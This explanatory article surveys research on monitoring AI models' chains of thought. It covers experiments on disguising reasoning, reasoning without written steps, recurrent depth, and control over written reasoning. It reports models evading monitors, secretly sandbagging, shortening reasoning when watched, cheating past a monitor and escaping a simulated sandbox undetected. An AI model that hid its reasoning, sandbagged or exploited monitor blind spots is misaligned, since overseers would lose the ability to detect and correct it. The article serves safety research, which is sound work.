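Paraphrasing, translation and decoding work only on text a model has written. If a model can work out a harmful plan entirely inside its network, it needs no cipher or private vocabulary, and a monitor has nothing to read until the model acts. How much a model can hide this way depends on how hard the plan is and how much reasoning the model can do without writing.

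### Disguising reasoning that a model needs

Korbak and colleagues based their case for monitoring on the idea that a model must use its chain of thought as working memory for hard enough tasks. In another 2025 paper, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this need also makes the reasoning hard to disguise. They reasoned that the text may only justify an answer the model already had if the model does about as well when it answers immediately, but that the text is part of the computation if the model does much better with it.

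Monitors had missed things in earlier experiments by other researchers. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that Emmons and colleagues attributed these failures to the models not needing the text they wrote. A model that doesn't need the text loses nothing by leaving out what influenced it. Emmons and colleagues argued that when a model does need the text, a monitor can see what it is doing.

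In one experiment, a model had to answer a difficult science question while making its reasoning look like it was about a different science. Another model repeatedly revised the instructions to make the disguise more effective. Even so, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't evade the monitor without becoming much less accurate.

In August 2025 METR repeated this experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. It used only 152 of the 546 questions, those on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than 50 per cent better with written reasoning than without. One physics question asked how Maxwell's equations would change if a magnet could have a single pole. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its reasoning as a laboratory procedure for studying molecules, but it still had to keep track of electric and magnetic flux, and GPT-4o recognised the physics.

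METR scored each monitor by the probability that it would rate a disguised answer as more suspicious than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against the most effective disguise, o3 averaged 0.943 and GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.822, although GPT-4o-mini was weaker than the models it was monitoring. The Claude models and GPT-4o were about as easy to monitor as the Gemini models.

Monitors with these scores can still make many mistakes. One monitor reported 75 per cent confidence that an ordinary biology answer contained hidden chemistry, because the answer named two chemicals used in a laboratory technique. METR used instructions that Emmons and colleagues had refined for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the other models might have hidden more with instructions refined for them.

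In all these tests the models reasoned in their visible replies. When METR turned on the Claude models' separate reasoning mode, monitors caught them nearly every time, because the models began by writing out their plan to disguise the subject. METR warned against relying on this. The models had received the plan as an instruction, and a model with subtler aims, or one trained against a monitor, might not write its plan down.

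### Forty-minute problems with no written working

Emmons and colleagues' argument applies only to tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing down its reasoning. The UK institute estimates how hard a task must be to meet that condition by giving models mathematics problems and not letting them write any working. It measures the difficulty of the problems they can solve by the time a strong competition student would need.

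In December 2026 Taylor and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best of the models tested earlier had reached only about 6 minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are for a person, not how long the models took.

The exact figure is uncertain. The institute first estimated 30 minutes for Astra in September, but warned that some of the problems might have been in the model's training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes, though the figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Astra's limit was hard to locate because it solved nearly every task in the set. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models could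 pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Astra also did much better on tasks that require several steps in a row, such as following a chain of facts. A Transformer should need to write down intermediate steps for this kind of task once the chain is long enough.

Astra's result makes it harder to argue that a model is safe because it can't do much without writing. In the safety case that Schulz proposed, a developer first has to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without a chain of thought. The more a model can do without one, the more dangerous tasks the developer has to rule out. But a model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem at once may still be unable to plan a week of covert work. A student may spend most of those 40 minutes looking for an idea that takes only a few steps to apply.

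### Recurrent depth

Just before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built it with a technique called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth passes information through some of its layers several times before writing a token, whereas an ordinary Transformer passes it through each layer once.

Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them three times. Its depth is then 100 layers (40 + 20 × 3), with no extra parameters. This lets it take more consecutive steps before it has to write anything, and a smaller, cheaper model can perform like a larger one. If developers took this far enough, a model could do nearly all its reasoning in internal numbers, which researchers call "neuralese".

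In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's most advanced models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he did not deny that Astra uses recurrence.

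Pachocki's figure, if correct, implies a limit on what recurrence could do. Suppose GPT-4 could take 100 consecutive steps before each token and Astra could take 200. For a calculation of 10,000 consecutive steps, GPT-4 would have to write at least 100 tokens and Astra at least 50. Astra would still have to write during a long calculation, though 50 tokens is only a couple of sentences. Hashim reports that some critics objected to OpenAI taking any step in this direction, because they wanted companies never to give up monitorability for performance.

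Pachocki also said monitoring was fragile and getting worse for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). He promised to explain the reasons later, and OpenAI said it would add further monitoring of Astra's reasoning.

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026; translated into Chinese in 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and go back over their work less. He doesn't blame recurrence either. He points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80 per cent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to perform about as well, and that nobody calls Sol harder to interpret because it uses fewer.

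The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater ability explains much of the change but probably not all of it, because the decline is larger than earlier trends would suggest. The decline was also concentrated in tests where a model's reasoning could be used as evidence against it, such as those involving destructive actions or health advice. On some of the other tests, monitors did almost as well with Astra as with Sol. Shorter reasoning alone would not obviously produce this pattern, though the tests also differ in how much reasoning they require.

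In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of two abilities that make models harder to monitor: reasoning without a chain of thought, and controlling what goes into one. Better text prediction helps a model reason without a chain of thought, and so do some changes of architecture. Architecture can therefore matter, even if OpenAI is right that it mattered little for Astra. But developers train every new model to predict text well, so the ability to reason without a chain of thought would probably grow even if all developers agreed to avoid recurrent depth.

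### Controlling what goes into the reasoning

A model that still has to write down its reasoning could learn to leave out the parts that would alarm a monitor. OpenAI calls this kind of control over written reasoning "controllability". It is hard to measure in a model that would evade a monitor, so in March 2026 OpenAI instead measured how well models follow instructions about their reasoning. It gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, with instructions such as "use only lower-case letters" or "avoid certain words".

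No model followed the instructions in more than 15.4 per cent of its chains of thought, and the lowest score was 0.1 per cent. The models often detected that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. Telling them that a monitor was reading improved their compliance only slightly. Larger models had more control over their chains of thought, but all the models that OpenAI allowed to think for longer had less. The score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, fell by more than a factor of ten during its reinforcement learning.

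Six months later the results were different. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Astra followed the instructions in 60.9 per cent of these chains, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Like training on text written by models, reinforcement learning can increase this control, as OpenAI found in its November study. The small mathematics model had lost control during reinforcement learning, so the effect probably depends on the tasks and the model, and a developer can't count on further training to reduce this control. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that control may also increase because models now learn from text containing many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

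The UK institute tested a more relevant form of control by telling models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. This may be partly because small risks add up over a long text. A model with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping at each word would get through 1,000 words without a slip 90 per cent of the time, 10,000 words 37 per cent, and 30,000 words 5 per cent.

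OpenAI's results for Astra show a similar limit. When the company gave Astra a secret side task and guidance on how to do it, a monitor that read only the chain of thought mostly missed the task when the reasoning was shorter than about 10,000 tokens, but detected it much more often when the reasoning was longer.

Leaving something out when instructed is different from deciding to leave it out, and the institute gives no figures for how often models decide to do so in ordinary use. But Astra sometimes shortens its chain of thought without being told to when it knows that a monitor is reading, and it does so more when it is doing something it shouldn't. Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitoring at OpenAI, said that this sometimes let Astra evade monitors that read only its reasoning, while monitors that also read its actions remained reliable.

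### Reasoning that leaves out what matters

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can do steganographic reasoning. In its test, Astra could solve a secret mathematics problem alongside its main task, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics detected this every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks it can do without a chain of thought.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this conclusion is too reassuring. Someone plotting a revolution can still use a notebook that the secret police will read, by writing down details such as train times and leaving out the plot. Likewise, a model might need its chain of thought for most of a harmful task without having to write down the part that makes it harmful.

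Bürger and colleagues found something like this in an experiment where nobody had asked the models to hide anything. Four open models diagnosed patients from their symptoms, test results and personal details. The researchers looked at cases where a model gave the right diagnosis less than 1 per cent of the time without written reasoning, so the reasoning could not just justify an answer the model already had. They tested whether the written reasoning mentioned what had influenced the diagnosis.

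To measure the influence of a detail such as the patient's sex, they compared how often the model was right with that detail and without it:

minimum influence = (accuracy with the detail − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the detail

Suppose a model is right 50 per cent of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40 per cent when it doesn't. The patient's sex must then have contributed to at least a fifth of the right answers (10/50), which is called the minimum influence. To score the model, the researchers divided the share of right answers whose reasoning mentioned this influence by the minimum influence. If only 2 per cent mentioned it, the score would be 0.1 out of a maximum of 1.

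In one difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the right answers that needed written reasoning, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24 per cent. The models' output almost never mentioned these influences. Bürger and colleagues think a model may need written reasoning for one part of a problem, such as converting test results into familiar units, while taking account of the patient's sex in a single pass through its network.

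The models in METR's experiment did not have this option because they had to disguise the entire solution. Bürger and colleagues expect a monitor to do well when what it is looking for itself requires many consecutive steps. So a developer needs to know whether the incriminating part of a plan requires long reasoning, not just whether the whole plan does.

Some kinds of misconduct probably need very little written reasoning. To sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, a model mostly has to decide to give a wrong answer. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag secretly, it evaded even monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged without being told to. Investigators could still look for scores that don't fit with what the model can do elsewhere.

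### What an imperfect monitor can still catch

The computer scientist James Mickens argued in 2026 that monitoring based on language can never be fully sound, meaning it can never be guaranteed to catch everything it is supposed to catch. The medical results support his argument, because the models' text could be accurate, readable and necessary and still omit something that changed the answer. A better translator or a more capable reader would not fix this.

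A monitor can still be useful without being sound. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that in practical settings, monitors that read a model's reasoning do better than those that read only its actions, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. Jordan Taylor of the UK institute, giving a personal view in May 2026, wrote that AIs that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught.

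A monitor also has more than one chance to catch repeated misconduct. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of suspicious steps and a plan needs five of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of step at all, a model can repeat that step without being caught. Baker and colleagues' penalised agent learned to cheat in a way that its monitor almost always missed. The protection an imperfect monitor gives therefore depends on whether the model can learn what the monitor misses.

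The UK institute's own tests show how useful a monitor can be when it reads only actions. Models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach and do. In the most weakly protected version, a pre-release copy of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of sessions, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all sessions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

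According to 凤凰网, the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. OpenAI is trying to find out why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning and whether it can undo this in later models.

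Developers are also working on monitors that read a model's activations, and companies already use the simplest ones in some products. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and concluded that such methods were not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason mainly in internal numbers would eventually replace those that write their reasoning down.
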